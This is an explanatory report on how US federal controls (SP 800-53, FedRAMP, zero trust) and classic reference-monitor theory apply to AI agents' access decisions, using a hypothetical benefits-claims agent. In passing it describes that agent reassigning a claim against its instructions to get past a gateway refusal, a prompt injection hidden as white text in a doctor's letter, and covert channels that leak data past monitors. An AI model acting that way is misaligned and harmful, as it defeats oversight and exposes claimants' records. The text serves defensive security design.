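# US federal security controls for AI access decisions: SP 800-53, FedRAMP and zero trust

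## What an access decision is, and how a US federal system gets permission to run

An access decision determines whether a given subject may perform a given action on a given resource at that moment, such as whether an employee may open a folder or a program may write to a disk. US federal rules govern how an agency's computer systems make these decisions, where they enforce them and what records they keep. Much of the detail is in SP 800-53, a catalog of numbered safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. A separate program, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), vets the commercial cloud services that agencies buy. Agencies have also been moving toward zero trust, a design that doesn't treat a request as trustworthy merely because it comes from inside the agency's own network. All of this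 predates AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act on other systems, and agencies now have to fit agents into the existing framework.

### A request for one file

Suppose a benefits agency gives its caseworkers an AI agent that prepares disability claims for review. A caseworker opens a claim and tells the agent to summarize the medical evidence. The evidence is in the claimant's file in a records database, so the agent sends a request to read the file.

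In a well-built system, that request goes to a gateway before it can reach the database. The gateway holds the request and checks with a separate policy service whether this agent, working for this caseworker, may read this file now. The policy service applies a rule that the agency has written, for instance that an agent may read a file only while the caseworker it works for has that claim assigned and open. It returns yes or no, and the gateway lets the request through or blocks it. Either way, a logging service records the agent, the caseworker, the file, the time, the rule and the answer.

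The example is invented, but the government is moving toward something similar. On September 29, 2026, it launched America.gov, a portal where people ask questions about federal services in plain language. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the portal runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and Medicare enrollment should follow later in the year. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the order establishing the portal leaves agencies with custody and control of their own records and systems. Presumably, the agency that holds a record still makes the access decision when a request arrives through the portal.

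Each part of the example has a standard name. The *subject* is whoever or whatever makes the request, here the agent. The *resource* is what it wants, here the file. The agency's rule is the *policy*. Security engineers call the policy service a policy decision point and the gateway a policy enforcement point. *Enforcement* means allowing or blocking the request, and the *log* is the record. The agent and the software that runs it make up the *governed system*, whose actions the policy restricts.

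Access control can fail if the governed system can alter or bypass any of the other parts. If the agent can choose the identity under which it sends requests, it can send them as a supervisor, and every later step will work as designed but give the wrong result. If it can edit the policy, it can add a rule that permits everything, and the policy service will apply it. If a reporting copy of the database sits on the same network with no gateway in front of it, the agent may be able to read the data there, so the gateway on the main database protects very little. Write access to the log doesn't give the agent any files, but it can let the agent hide which files it read.

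A subtler risk is that an agent can change the facts used in the decision. The rule above depends on whether a claim is assigned to the caseworker. An agent that helps with claims may well have permission, for good reasons, to update the assignment field. It can then give itself access to any claim file by first changing the claim's assignment, without altering the policy, the gateway or the log.

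The remedy is enforcement separation, which means making and enforcing access decisions where the governed system cannot alter or avoid them. The alternative is a guardrail, a restriction that relies on the model's training, its instructions or a filter on its inputs and outputs. An instruction such as "Do not open files you do not need" is a guardrail. It may work nearly all of the time, but it fails whenever the model does not follow it.

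### An AI that asks and an AI that decides

The phrase "AI access decisions" covers two questions. The first is what an AI system may access. Here the AI is the subject, as in the benefits case. The second is whether an AI system may decide who may access what.

Suppose the agency replaced its policy service with a language model that reads each request, considers the caseworker's typed reason, and approves or denies access. The model would then be part of the system that enforces access rules. A cleverly worded reason might cause the model to approve a request it should deny. Two identical requests might get different answers, and an auditor could no longer work out the correct answer by reading the rule. In an intermediate design, a model scores how unusual a request looks, and a written rule blocks any request above a set score. An auditor can still read that rule, but anyone who can influence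 the score can influence the decision. An agency needs to decide both what its agents may access and whether a model may grant access, because it can be strict about one and careless about the other.

### Permission for the whole system

Before the agent sends its first request, the agency needs an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system. "Authorization" in this federal sense is much broader than the single access decision that engineers use the same word for.

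The *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that unauthorized access, use or alteration would cause. This part of the act, now in the U.S. Code under *Federal agency responsibilities*, also covers systems that a contractor operates on the agency's behalf. The benefits agency therefore cannot pass the responsibility to the company that sold it the agent. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agencies' security policies, and the Department of Homeland Security administers how civilian agencies carry them out.

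The agency next works out how much harm a failure could do. It uses NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, or FIPS 199, which looks separately at confidentiality, integrity and availability. For each of them, FIPS 199 defines low impact as a limited adverse effect on the agency's operations, its assets or individuals, moderate as a serious effect, and high as a severe or catastrophic one. The system as a whole then takes the highest of the three ratings, a rule that the SP 800-53 control *RA-2 Security Categorization* calls the high-water mark:

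system impact = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

For the benefits system, the agency might rate a leak of medical files as moderate, a corrupted file as moderate and a day's outage as low, which makes the system moderate. If it decided that a corrupted file could cut off a payment somebody lives on, and rated integrity high, the whole system would become high and need the more demanding set of safeguards throughout. These ratings measure how bad a loss would be, not how likely it is. Adding an AI agent to a database of medical files may make a leak much more likely without changing the impact level. The agency has to identify that change later, when it assesses risk.

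The impact level determines the baseline, the set of SP 800-53 controls (numbered safeguards) that a system of that level needs by default. The agency then adjusts that set to fit its system. NIST can also publish an overlay, a ready-made adjustment for one kind of system or use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a project to write overlays for AI, including separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents working together. In October 2026 the project page still described them as future work, so an agency that wants to run an AI agent must start from the general catalog and do much of the tailoring itself.

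Executive Order 14434, which the White House published on September 29, 2026 as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed its overlays three weeks later. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), the order adopts the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves older documents unchanged. The new name therefore covers the same technology as before, and does not mean "superintelligence" in the older sense of a machine that outperforms people at everything. The statutes still use "artificial intelligence", and "AI" remains the clearer term.

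Once the controls are in place, assessors test them, and almost every system still has something to fix. The agency lists the remaining fixes in a plan of action and milestones, which NIST's questions and answers on the process place in the assessment step. The agency then analyzes the remaining risk and responds to it before deciding whether to authorize the system.

One senior official makes that decision. Under the control *CA-6 Authorization*, the agency assigns this official, who must authorize the system before it begins operating. NIST's glossary defines the authorizing official as someone with the authority to take formal responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. An authorization to operate therefore means that the official has reviewed the known weaknesses and accepted responsibility for them. It does not guarantee that the agent will never read a file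 it should not.

Oversight continues after a system is authorized. FISMA requires the agency to test the controls of every system in its inventory at least once a year, and an inspector general or another independent evaluator reviews the agency's security program annually. The agency must also notify Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has occurred.

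### When the model runs in someone else's cloud

The benefits agency probably rents the model from a company as a cloud service instead of running it on its own machines. FedRAMP assesses the evidence about a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the assessment. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and Responsibilities of Agencies*, that assessment is presumed adequate for an agency's own authorization, but the agency keeps its FISMA duties. An agency head who sees a demonstrable need can still add requirements. The section's repeal takes effect on December 23, 2027, unless Congress acts first.

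Many people took a "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted a product's risk. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* calls this confusion long-standing and gives it as the reason for new terms. The program now issues a "certification" and has replaced the low, moderate and high labels with classes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) matches Class B to the old low, C to moderate and D to high, with Class A as a new transitional tier. This mapping is useful but can mislead, because the class applies to the provider's service and the agency must still set the impact level of its own system.

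FedRAMP (2026) requires an authorization to operate for any federal system that uses a certified service. Agencies authorize the federal system as a whole, including the cloud service and the controls they must operate themselves, and FedRAMP warns them never to authorize the cloud service on its own. In the benefits case, certification gives the agency some information about how the provider protects the machines that run the model. It does not determine whether the agent may read a particular claimant's file, which depends on the policy the agency wrote and the gateway it configured.

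### Which documents bind

| Document | Issuer | Force for a civilian agency |
|---|---|---|
| FISMA | Congress | Law |
| FIPS 199 and FIPS 200 | NIST, with the approval of the Secretary of Commerce | Mandatory standards |
| Circular A-130 and Memorandum M-24-15 | OMB | Mandatory policy |
| Binding operational directives and emergency directives | Department of Homeland Security | Compulsory |
| FedRAMP Consolidated Rules | FedRAMP | Mandatory where a rule says "must" |
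| SP 800-53 | NIST | A guideline that FIPS 200 obliges agencies to use |
| NIST's guidance on AI | NIST | Voluntary |

OMB's Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), contains the government's definition of authorization to operate. OMB's Memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, dates from the Biden administration and remains in force. FedRAMP's 2026 rules cite it throughout, and FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* treats it as a source of duties that agencies "may not" ignore. FedRAMP has no enforcement powers of its own, but agencies that disregard its rules risk findings from OMB, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress.

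NIST writes its special publications, including SP 800-53, as guidelines, which are not binding on their own. However, FIPS 200, which is mandatory, requires each agency to select its controls from the SP 800-53 catalog. This makes the catalog effectively mandatory for federal systems, though agencies keep some freedom to adjust it. A company with no federal business can ignore these documents. In FIPS 199, for example, NIST wrote that agency officials "shall use" its categories but only invited states and private operators of critical infrastructure to consider them.

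FISMA classifies military command systems, intelligence systems and classified systems as national security systems. Under *44 U.S.C. § 3557*, they must follow separate standards issued as the President directs. A routine payroll or personnel system does not count as one just because it supports a military mission.

### Three ways for the agent to go wrong

An agent can reach the wrong file for quite different reasons, and outside enforcement does not help equally with all of them.

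The agent can request the wrong file by mistake. Suppose the caseworker wants a summary for a claimant named Maria Lopez, and the agent requests the file of another claimant with the same name. If the second claim is assigned to a different caseworker, the gateway blocks the request and no harm follows. If the same caseworker has both claims open, the request is within policy, and nobody notices the mistake until the summary mentions an operation the claimant never had.

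An attacker can hijack the agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material a model reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions. For example, someone could hide a sentence in a doctor's letter, in white type on a white page, telling any AI that reads it to collect other claimants' files and paste them into its reply. The agent then sends its requests under its own valid identity. Good policy limits the damage to files the agent could already reach, which is a strong argument for letting it reach few. It does not protect the file the agent is properly working on unless the agency also controls what the agent may send out.

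The agent can also take an uninstructed action, a significant step that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. Suppose the gateway refuses a file because the claim is assigned to someone else. The agent's instructions forbid it to change assignments, but it changes the assignment field anyway and tries again so that it can finish its summary. Because the agent is now trying to get around the enforcement, every gap in the separation matters more than it would with an agent that accepts a refusal. Guardrails are a weak fallback in this case because the model has already failed to follow its instructions.

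The policy service cannot tell these cases apart, because a request to read a file doesn't include a reason the service could trust. Often the log doesn't show the difference either. An entry showing that the agent reassigned a claim and then read the file would look the same if the agent had been following an instruction in white text.

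## 1972 to 2000: the reference monitor and the proven limits of outside enforcement

By 1972 the US Air Force had a similar problem with human users. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, because a separate machine for each level of secrecy cost too much and made it harder to share information. Until then it had mostly required every user of a machine to be cleared for the most secret material on it, and had guarded the site and the communication lines. Those precautions stop outsiders, but they don't stop someone with a valid account from writing and running a program to read files above his clearance.

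Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, called this person the malicious user and set out an expert panel's plan for defending against him. The panel thought no commercial system of the time could stop him. Manufacturers had designed their controls to contain accidents, and a programmer who set out to defeat them could take over the operating system, the program that runs the machine for all its users. "Tiger teams" of testers had attacked a number of systems, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded. Anderson put little weight on such tests, because a system that passes one may still have a flaw that a better team would have found.

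### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object and entries such as "read" or "write".

A reference monitor depends on the hardware and software that implement it. Anderson set three requirements for this mechanism, which SP 800-53 later adopted as control AC-25: it must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be analyzed and tested completely.

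He cited the HIS 635 computer, running the GCOS III operating system, as an example that failed on all three counts.

- **Always invoked.** A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program needs the operating system's help to read a disk or print a page, and most of GCOS III ran with that memory check suspended. A malicious user could therefore try to get the operating system to fetch something for him that his own program could not reach.
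- **Small enough to verify.** A defender of the machine might answer that GCOS III did the checking itself. In that case the mechanism included 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, counting supporting software, and nobody could analyze them all. Any of them might open a way around the checks.
- **Tamper-proof.** Testers had already broken into GCOS III several times. Someone who controls the operating system can rewrite the table or switch the checks off.

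The size requirement differs from the others because a large mechanism may still work perfectly. But the owner has no good reason to believe that it does, which matters a great deal to an official who has to certify the system.

Anderson was also skeptical of adding security to a finished system, because designers who had never planned for an attacker would have left too many gaps to patch. But he allowed that an existing machine could serve users with different clearances if they could only query a database and had no way to write programs. This exception suggests that limiting what a subject can do reduces what the security mechanism has to withstand. Even on such a machine, everyone who built or maintained the software had to be trustworthy, because any of them could plant a hidden "trap door" that turned the checks off.

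The reference monitor concept assumed reliable user identification, a physically secure machine, protected communication lines and working hardware, among other things. The monitor controlled only what a program could reach. Once a program had permission to read a file, the monitor did not control what the program did with the contents.

### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) took up that gap. Suppose a company (the "customer") runs its confidential records through a program that somebody else wrote (the "service"). The service has to read the records to do its job, so the customer cannot protect them by refusing access. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing the records to the service's owner. Lampson notes that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

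The service could leak the records in obvious ways, such as writing them to a file in its owner's directory or sending a message to another program the owner controls. Ordinary access rules can block these. The bill is harder to control because the owner must receive a copy, and the service can encode information in the amount. Restricting the bill's form reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.

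File locks can leak a secret more subtly. Many systems prevent one program from writing a file while another is reading it. A service with permission only to read a file can therefore signal 1 by opening it and 0 by leaving it closed, and a second program can read the signal by trying to open the same file for writing. Lampson's version uses three files, one to carry the bit and two to signal "sent" and "received", so that the programs stay in step. The secret never appears in any of the files, and each attempt to open them is permitted, so a reference monitor that checked every attempt would detect no violation.

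The service can also send data without using files. UNC's course notes describe a version in which it computes hard for a fixed interval to send a 1 and sleeps for the same interval to send a 0, while an accomplice watches how busy the machine is. Other users' work adds noise, but a suitable encoding can still get the message through.

Lampson called a route like this a covert channel, meaning one not meant to carry information at all. He classed file locks separately, as a misuse of storage. Later usage was broader, and *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a paper about the early time-sharing system Multics, includes storage among the covert channels. It gives a classic case in which one process fills a table that the whole system shares, and a process with lower authorization finds out whether the table is full.

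The surest remedy is total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because even reading a disk involves the operating system. He proposed instead that a confined program could call other programs if the customer trusted them or if they were confined too. The operating system would have to be trusted, and so would have to close every leak it made possible. For bills and system load, the customer would specify in advance what the channel could show, and the operating system would make the program conform, perhaps by slowing it down or generating dummy disk activity.

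That can take a lot of resources, so Lampson offered a less demanding alternative, accepting some leakage but limiting its rate. How much this helps depends on the secret's size. At one bit per second, leaking a gigabyte of files would take more than 250 years, but leaking a nine-digit identity number would take about 30 seconds.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he called his own case a plausibility argument. Steven Lipner, who had served on Anderson's panel, replied in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that designers could close the storage channels and the legitimate ones, such as the bill, with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

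### The confused deputy

Lampson's service leaks data because its owner wants it to. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows that a program written without malice can also cause damage. Its story, which Hardy describes as nearly true, took place in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

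No one had bypassed or tampered with the access check, and it correctly determined that the compiler could write to SYSX. But the compiler held authority from two sources. Its permission for SYSX was meant for the statistics, and the user's permissions were meant for the debugging output. The compiler could not indicate which authority it was using for which file.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds them all inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler for each new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained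 fourteen "ands" and "ors".

His preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not send the output there just by typing the file's name.

The distinction Hardy drew is real, although he was senior architect at a company that built a capability system and so was not a neutral judge of the alternatives. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems and ordinary access control systems are fundamentally different. They also gave the first formal definition, in terms of programming languages, of a program free of confused deputy attacks.

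### What a monitor can enforce

By the end of the century, engineers knew of several ways for harm to get past a working monitor, but they had no exact account of which policies a monitor could enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* provided one in 2000. It analyzed mechanisms that watch a program run, one step at a time, and halt it when it is about to break the policy. Schneider called this class EM, for execution monitoring. It includes reference monitors, firewalls and most of the enforcement mechanisms built into operating systems and hardware.

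Schneider treats a run of a program as a finite or infinite sequence of steps. A policy, in the broadest sense, is any test that the whole set of a program's possible runs can pass or fail. A monitor of this kind cannot apply every such test because it is limited by what it can observe.

It sees only the run in front of it. The policy must therefore come down to a test, written here as ok, that each run passes or fails by itself:

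program S satisfies the policy ⇔ ok(r) for every possible run r of S

It also cannot see the future. If a run has already broken the policy, the monitor cannot let it continue in the hope that later steps will put things right, because the program might stop before they happen. So a partial run t that fails must go on failing however it continues:

not ok(t) ⇒ not ok(t followed by anything)

And the monitor has to act at some definite moment, so any run that fails must already have failed after finitely many steps:

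not ok(r) ⇒ not ok(some finite opening part of r)

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, where the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterward can undo it. Schneider's theorem is that no EM mechanism can exactly enforce a policy that is not a safety property.

A monitor can enforce a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether a read has happened. It lets messages through until then, and afterward halts the program at the first attempt to send one. Ordinary access control works the same way, with an attempt at a forbidden operation as the bad thing.

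A monitor cannot enforce a rule that a seller who has taken a customer's payment must eventually provide the service. It can stop the seller's program from doing anything else after the payment, but the program can still do nothing. The rule is never irreparably broken, because the service might still come at the next step, and halting the program would prevent it from ever coming.

Adding a deadline turns this kind of rule into a safety property, because the bad thing now happens when time runs out. A monitor can enforce a deadline counted in the program's own steps, but not one in seconds, because halting the program does not stop the clock. The theorem therefore gives an upper limit, since EM mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, and not all of those. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the analysis by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe,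 such as the passing of time.

Secrecy rules face a different obstacle, which matters again in the 2026 dispute over containing AI models. Suppose a program reads a secret number and prints "0". That output reveals nothing if the program always prints "0", but it reveals one bit if the program prints "0" for even numbers and "1" for odd ones. The two cases differ only in what the program would have printed for other numbers. A rule against information flow therefore can't be checked by looking at each run by itself, and no EM mechanism can enforce it exactly.

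A monitor can still enforce a stricter policy, such as the ban on messages after a file read, which prevents many leaks but also blocks harmless messages. Schneider points out that, without a limit on strictness, this approach leads to a policy that is perfectly safe because it permits no runs at all. The stricter rule also works only if the monitor recognizes every way of sending a message, and he warns that some of these may lie deep inside the program. A policy writer could miss channels such as Lampson's bills and file locks.

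The theorem also assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step, can stop the program and runs where the program cannot alter it. The first and third assumptions are close to Anderson's requirements that a mechanism be always invoked and tamper-proof. If those assumptions fail, the monitor may be unable to enforce even policies that the theorem does not rule out.

The result does not prove that outside enforcement can never protect secrets. It excludes tools that examine a program's code before it runs to work out what every possible run would do, and tools that rewrite the code first. Schneider left open how much more these tools could enforce.

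Later researchers gave the monitor more power. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes, in set-theoretic terms, monitors that can insert actions of their own and suppress a program's actions without stopping the program.

Editing monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. In the seller's case, an editing monitor could hold the payment until the program had delivered the service, so the customer would pay nothing for a sale abandoned halfway. This works only if the program can deliver the service before receiving the payment; otherwise, it would wait forever. An editing monitor also still examines only one run at a time, so it cannot enforce an exact rule against information flow.

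### Separate names for decision and enforcement

In Anderson's reference monitor, one mechanism both decided whether to allow a reference and enforced the decision. Standards bodies began to treat these as separate jobs in the 1990s. In November 1995, ITU-T, the telecommunication standards arm of the United Nations, approved an access control framework that also became an international standard. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1996) has an annex on where to locate the components for each job, and calls the deciding component the "access decision function".

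The terms policy decision point (PDP) and policy enforcement point (PEP), still in use today, came from network engineering. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, was working on how routers should share out bandwidth. A 1997 draft of its *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* already used both terms. The final version, by Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000), is RFC 2753.

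In this design, a router receives a request to reserve capacity for a data flow such as a video call. The PEP in the router then sends a decision request to the PDP, which is typically on a separate policy server. The PDP applies the policy, consulting other databases if needed, and returns a decision that the PEP must carry out. The PEP must contact the PDP even when the request contains no policy information, so that nobody can escape the policy by leaving that information out. The PDP can also change its decision later.

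This was a way to manage many routers consistently, with looser requirements than Anderson's. Yavatkar and colleagues allowed the PDP to run on the same machine as the PEP. They also allowed a network to enforce policy at only some of its nodes, such as those on its boundary, and to accept requests from trusted nodes without necessarily consulting the PDP. A system can therefore have both a PDP and a PEP and still lack enforcement separation.

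The terms then moved from bandwidth to access control in general. OASIS (2002), an industry standards consortium, used them in the specification of XACML, a common language for writing access policies. Large organizations had been configuring their mail systems, remote-access gateways and other enforcement points one by one. This made policy changes expensive and unreliable, and made it almost impossible to see an organization's policy as a whole. With XACML, an organization could write a policy once and apply it at many points. According to TechTarget's *XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language)*, OASIS ratified the first version in February 2003.

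XACML also named a policy administration point, which creates the policies, and a policy information point, which supplies facts about the subject, the resource and the circumstances. When a request arrives, the PEP passes it to a component that gathers those facts and puts everything into a standard form. The PDP then evaluates the policy and returns "Permit", "Deny", "Indeterminate" or "NotApplicable". It can attach obligations, which are actions the PEP must perform when it enforces the decision. A PEP that does not understand an obligation must deny access.

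The policy writer also has to choose how to combine rules that disagree. Under "deny-overrides" a single denial is enough to refuse a request, and under "permit-overrides" a single permission is enough to grant it, so the same rules can give opposite answers. This flexibility makes XACML useful to a large organization, but reviewers have much more to check than they would with a table of subjects and objects.

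In the benefits agency's system, the PDP would receive the claim assignments through a policy information point, which therefore needs as much protection as the PDP.

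## 2005 to 2020: SP 800-53 and FedRAMP turn the principle into a list of controls

The reference monitor is a single mechanism that a system either has or lacks. SP 800-53, which NIST first issued in 2005, splits security into hundreds of separate controls that an agency can select, adjust and test one at a time. This suits a government that runs many systems and designed hardly any of them around a reference monitor. But it also lets an agency adopt some parts of Anderson's design without the others, so it matters which parts are compulsory.

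### How the catalog works

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. Most of the controls on access decisions are in two families, Access Control (AC) and System and Communications Protection (SC). Each family contains base controls, such as AC-6 on least privilege, and many base controls have enhancements that add to or strengthen them. For example, the enhancement AC-6(9) requires the system to log the use of privileged functions. An agency can't select an enhancement without its base control. An enhancement's number doesn't indicate its strength or importance.

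Many controls also contain blanks for the agency to fill in, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. AC-7 limits failed logon attempts, but the agency chooses how many to allow, over what period, and whether the system then locks the account, delays the next attempt or alerts an administrator. Assessors test the system against the completed control, so one agency could pass AC-7 with a limit of three attempts and another with a limit of thirty, unless some other policy sets the number.

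NIST publishes the low, moderate and high baselines in a companion volume, SP 800-53B, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). An independent copy of the catalog, myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, lists 149 controls and enhancements in the low baseline and 370 in the high one.

The agency then tailors its baseline by dropping controls that don't apply, setting the controls' parameters, or adding controls from the catalog. It can also substitute a compensating control. For example, a small organization with too few staff to divide duties might audit more often instead. NIST requires the agency to account for every control in the baseline. The agency must explain why it dropped any control in the system's security plan, which the responsible officials approve.

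A system can inherit some controls instead of implementing them all itself. The benefits agency might run one firewall that protects all its systems. This saves money and makes the protection more uniform, but a mistake in the shared firewall exposes every system behind it.

The current release of the catalog, 5.2.0, dates from August 27, 2025, and CSF Tools' *NIST Special Publication 800-53* still listed it a year later. The release focuses on software updates and patches, and the list of changes in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) includes none of the ten controls described below. The baselines date from December 2020.

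### Deciding and enforcing

AC-3 (access enforcement) requires a system to enforce the access that the agency has approved under its policies. It covers users and processes acting on their behalf, so it applies to an AI agent without any change of wording. In the benefits case, the system must stop the AI agent from reading a file that the agency's rule puts off limits.

AC-3 does not specify where that check takes place. The agency could put it in a separate gateway or in a few lines of the agent's own software. Compliance also does not depend on whether the policy is sensible. If the agency had approved access to every claim file, the agent could read them all and the system would still meet AC-3.

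An enhancement, AC-3(3), describes mandatory access control, which is much stricter. A subject allowed to read information still can't pass it to unauthorized subjects or share its own privileges. The subject also can't change the access rules or the security attributes those rules depend on. If the benefits agency's policy treated a claim's assignment as one of those attributes, the agent could no longer reassign a claim to get its file. NIST specifies that the mechanism enforcing such a policy must meet the reference monitor concept in AC-25.

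AC-24 (access control decisions) requires the agency to apply its access decisions to each request before enforcement. The accompanying discussion separates the decision from its enforcement, as RFC 2753 did, and notes that different components can handle the two. An AI agent would therefore need a decision for each request for a file or a tool, rather than a single approval at the start of its session. The enhancement AC-24(1) protects authorization information on its way to the component that enforces it, since an agent might otherwise be able to forge an approval.

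AC-25 (reference monitor) requires a mechanism with Anderson's three properties for the access policies an agency names. The control's discussion, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, describes this mechanism as a key component of an operating system. An agency that adopted AC-25 could hardly let a language model approve or deny requests, since nobody knows how to analyze or test such a model completely. Many ordinary gateways would also fail, because the agency would have to show that the gateway's code and the operating system code protecting it were together small enough to verify.

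### Limiting the agent and the data

AC-6 (least privilege) allows a user or process only the access it needs for its assigned tasks. For example, an agent that summarizes medical evidence needs to read one file but doesn't need to change assignments. The control is hard to apply in practice because organizations often buy agents without specifying their tasks in advance, and are then tempted to grant whatever access a future task might require.

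Several enhancements to AC-6 protect the access controls themselves. AC-6(1) limits who may configure permissions and other security functions, and AC-6(10) stops ordinary accounts from disabling or circumventing controls. AC-6(8) nearly solves Hardy's confused deputy problem, because it prevents specified software from running with higher privileges than the person using it. If the benefits agent ran under a service account that could open every claim, a caseworker could use it to see files she can't open herself. AC-6(8) would prevent this, but it can also block legitimate access. At Tymshare it would have protected the billing records from the compiler, but the compiler would also have lost access to its own statistics file.

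AC-5 (separation of duties) requires the agency to identify duties that different individuals should perform and to set their access accordingly. NIST gives the example that people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. The control refers to individuals, so it covers AI agents only if the agency decides to extend it to them. It would be wise not to let an agent that works on claims also assign them. Having a second agent approve the first one's requests would help less than having a person approve them, especially if both agents use the same model, because the same hidden text might mislead both.

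AC-4 (information flow enforcement) governs where information may travel rather than who may read it, so it addresses the problem Lampson raised. Even if the agent is allowed to read a claimant's file, AC-4 requires the agency to enforce its rules on whether the contents may go into an email, a web request or another system. If the agency rents its model, the contents also go to the provider whenever the agent reads the file, and the rules need to cover that too.

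AC-4(4) requires systems to prevent encrypted information from bypassing flow controls, and NIST counts any encoding the filters do not recognize as encrypted. This standard is hard to meet with a language model, which can express the same diagnosis in many ways. Most of the other AC-4 enhancements concern specialized products for moving data between networks with different security policies. NIST notes that commercial off-the-shelf products generally lack the capabilities these enhancements describe.

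SC-7 (boundary protection) requires the agency to monitor and control communications at the system's outer boundary and at key points inside it. Under SC-7(5), the boundary blocks all traffic except what the agency has allowed. An AI agent behind such a boundary can't send a file to an attacker's website, even if hidden white text in a doctor's letter contains instructions to do so. It might still leak the file through an approved site that accepts text from anyone. SC-31 covers the analysis of covert channels, but it is not in any baseline.

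### Separating parts of the system

SC-39 (process isolation) requires a separate execution domain for each running process, which usually means its own area of memory. If the agent and the gateway run as separate processes on one computer, the agent can't overwrite the running gateway's code. But SC-39 doesn't protect a permission check that runs inside the agent's own process.

SC-2 (separation of system and user functionality) requires the agency to separate ordinary use of the system from its administration. The agency might put the caseworkers' screens on one server and the database administrators' tools on another. An AI agent that works through the caseworkers' screens should then be unable to reach the tools for changing accounts or permissions.

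SC-3 (security function isolation) requires a system to isolate its security functions from everything else. For an agent, this would mean putting the policy service, the gateway and the log behind a boundary that the agent's software can't cross. Of the controls in at least one baseline, SC-3 comes closest to enforcement separation.

### What the baselines leave out

| Control | Low | Moderate | High |
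|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3 Access enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AC-4 Information flow enforcement | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-5 Separation of duties | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-6 Least privilege | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-24 Access control decisions | No | No | No |
| AC-25 Reference monitor | No | No | No |
| SC-2 Separation of system and user functionality | No | Yes | Yes |
| SC-3 Security function isolation | No | No | Yes |
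| SC-7 Boundary protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SC-39 Process isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The control selections come from NIST's SP 800-53B. For national security systems, the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) governs control selection through its instruction *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022).

No baseline includes AC-24 or AC-25. Several enhancements that would matter for an agent are also in no baseline, including AC-3(3) on mandatory access control and AC-6(8) on software that has more privileges than its user. SC-7(10), on preventing data leaks, and SC-7(13), on isolating security tools from the rest of the system, are missing too. SC-7(18), which requires the system to stay secure when a boundary device fails, is only in the high baseline.

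The benefits system was rated moderate, so by default its agency doesn't have to separate the policy service from the agent. AC-3 would allow the agency to put the permission check inside the agent's own software. AC-6(10) would forbid the agent's account from disabling the check, but that rule depends on a barrier between the agent and the check, and this design has hardly any. The high baseline is better because it includes SC-3, but even there the agency doesn't have to show that the mechanism is small enough to verify.

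Suppliers notice which controls the baselines leave out, and they have little reason to build something expensive that their customers don't have to ask for. In compliance documentation for its Tanzu Application Service, a platform for running applications, VMware labeled AC-25 "P0 priority and not required for FISMA Moderate". An earlier revision of the catalog, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, gave the code P0 to controls outside every baseline.

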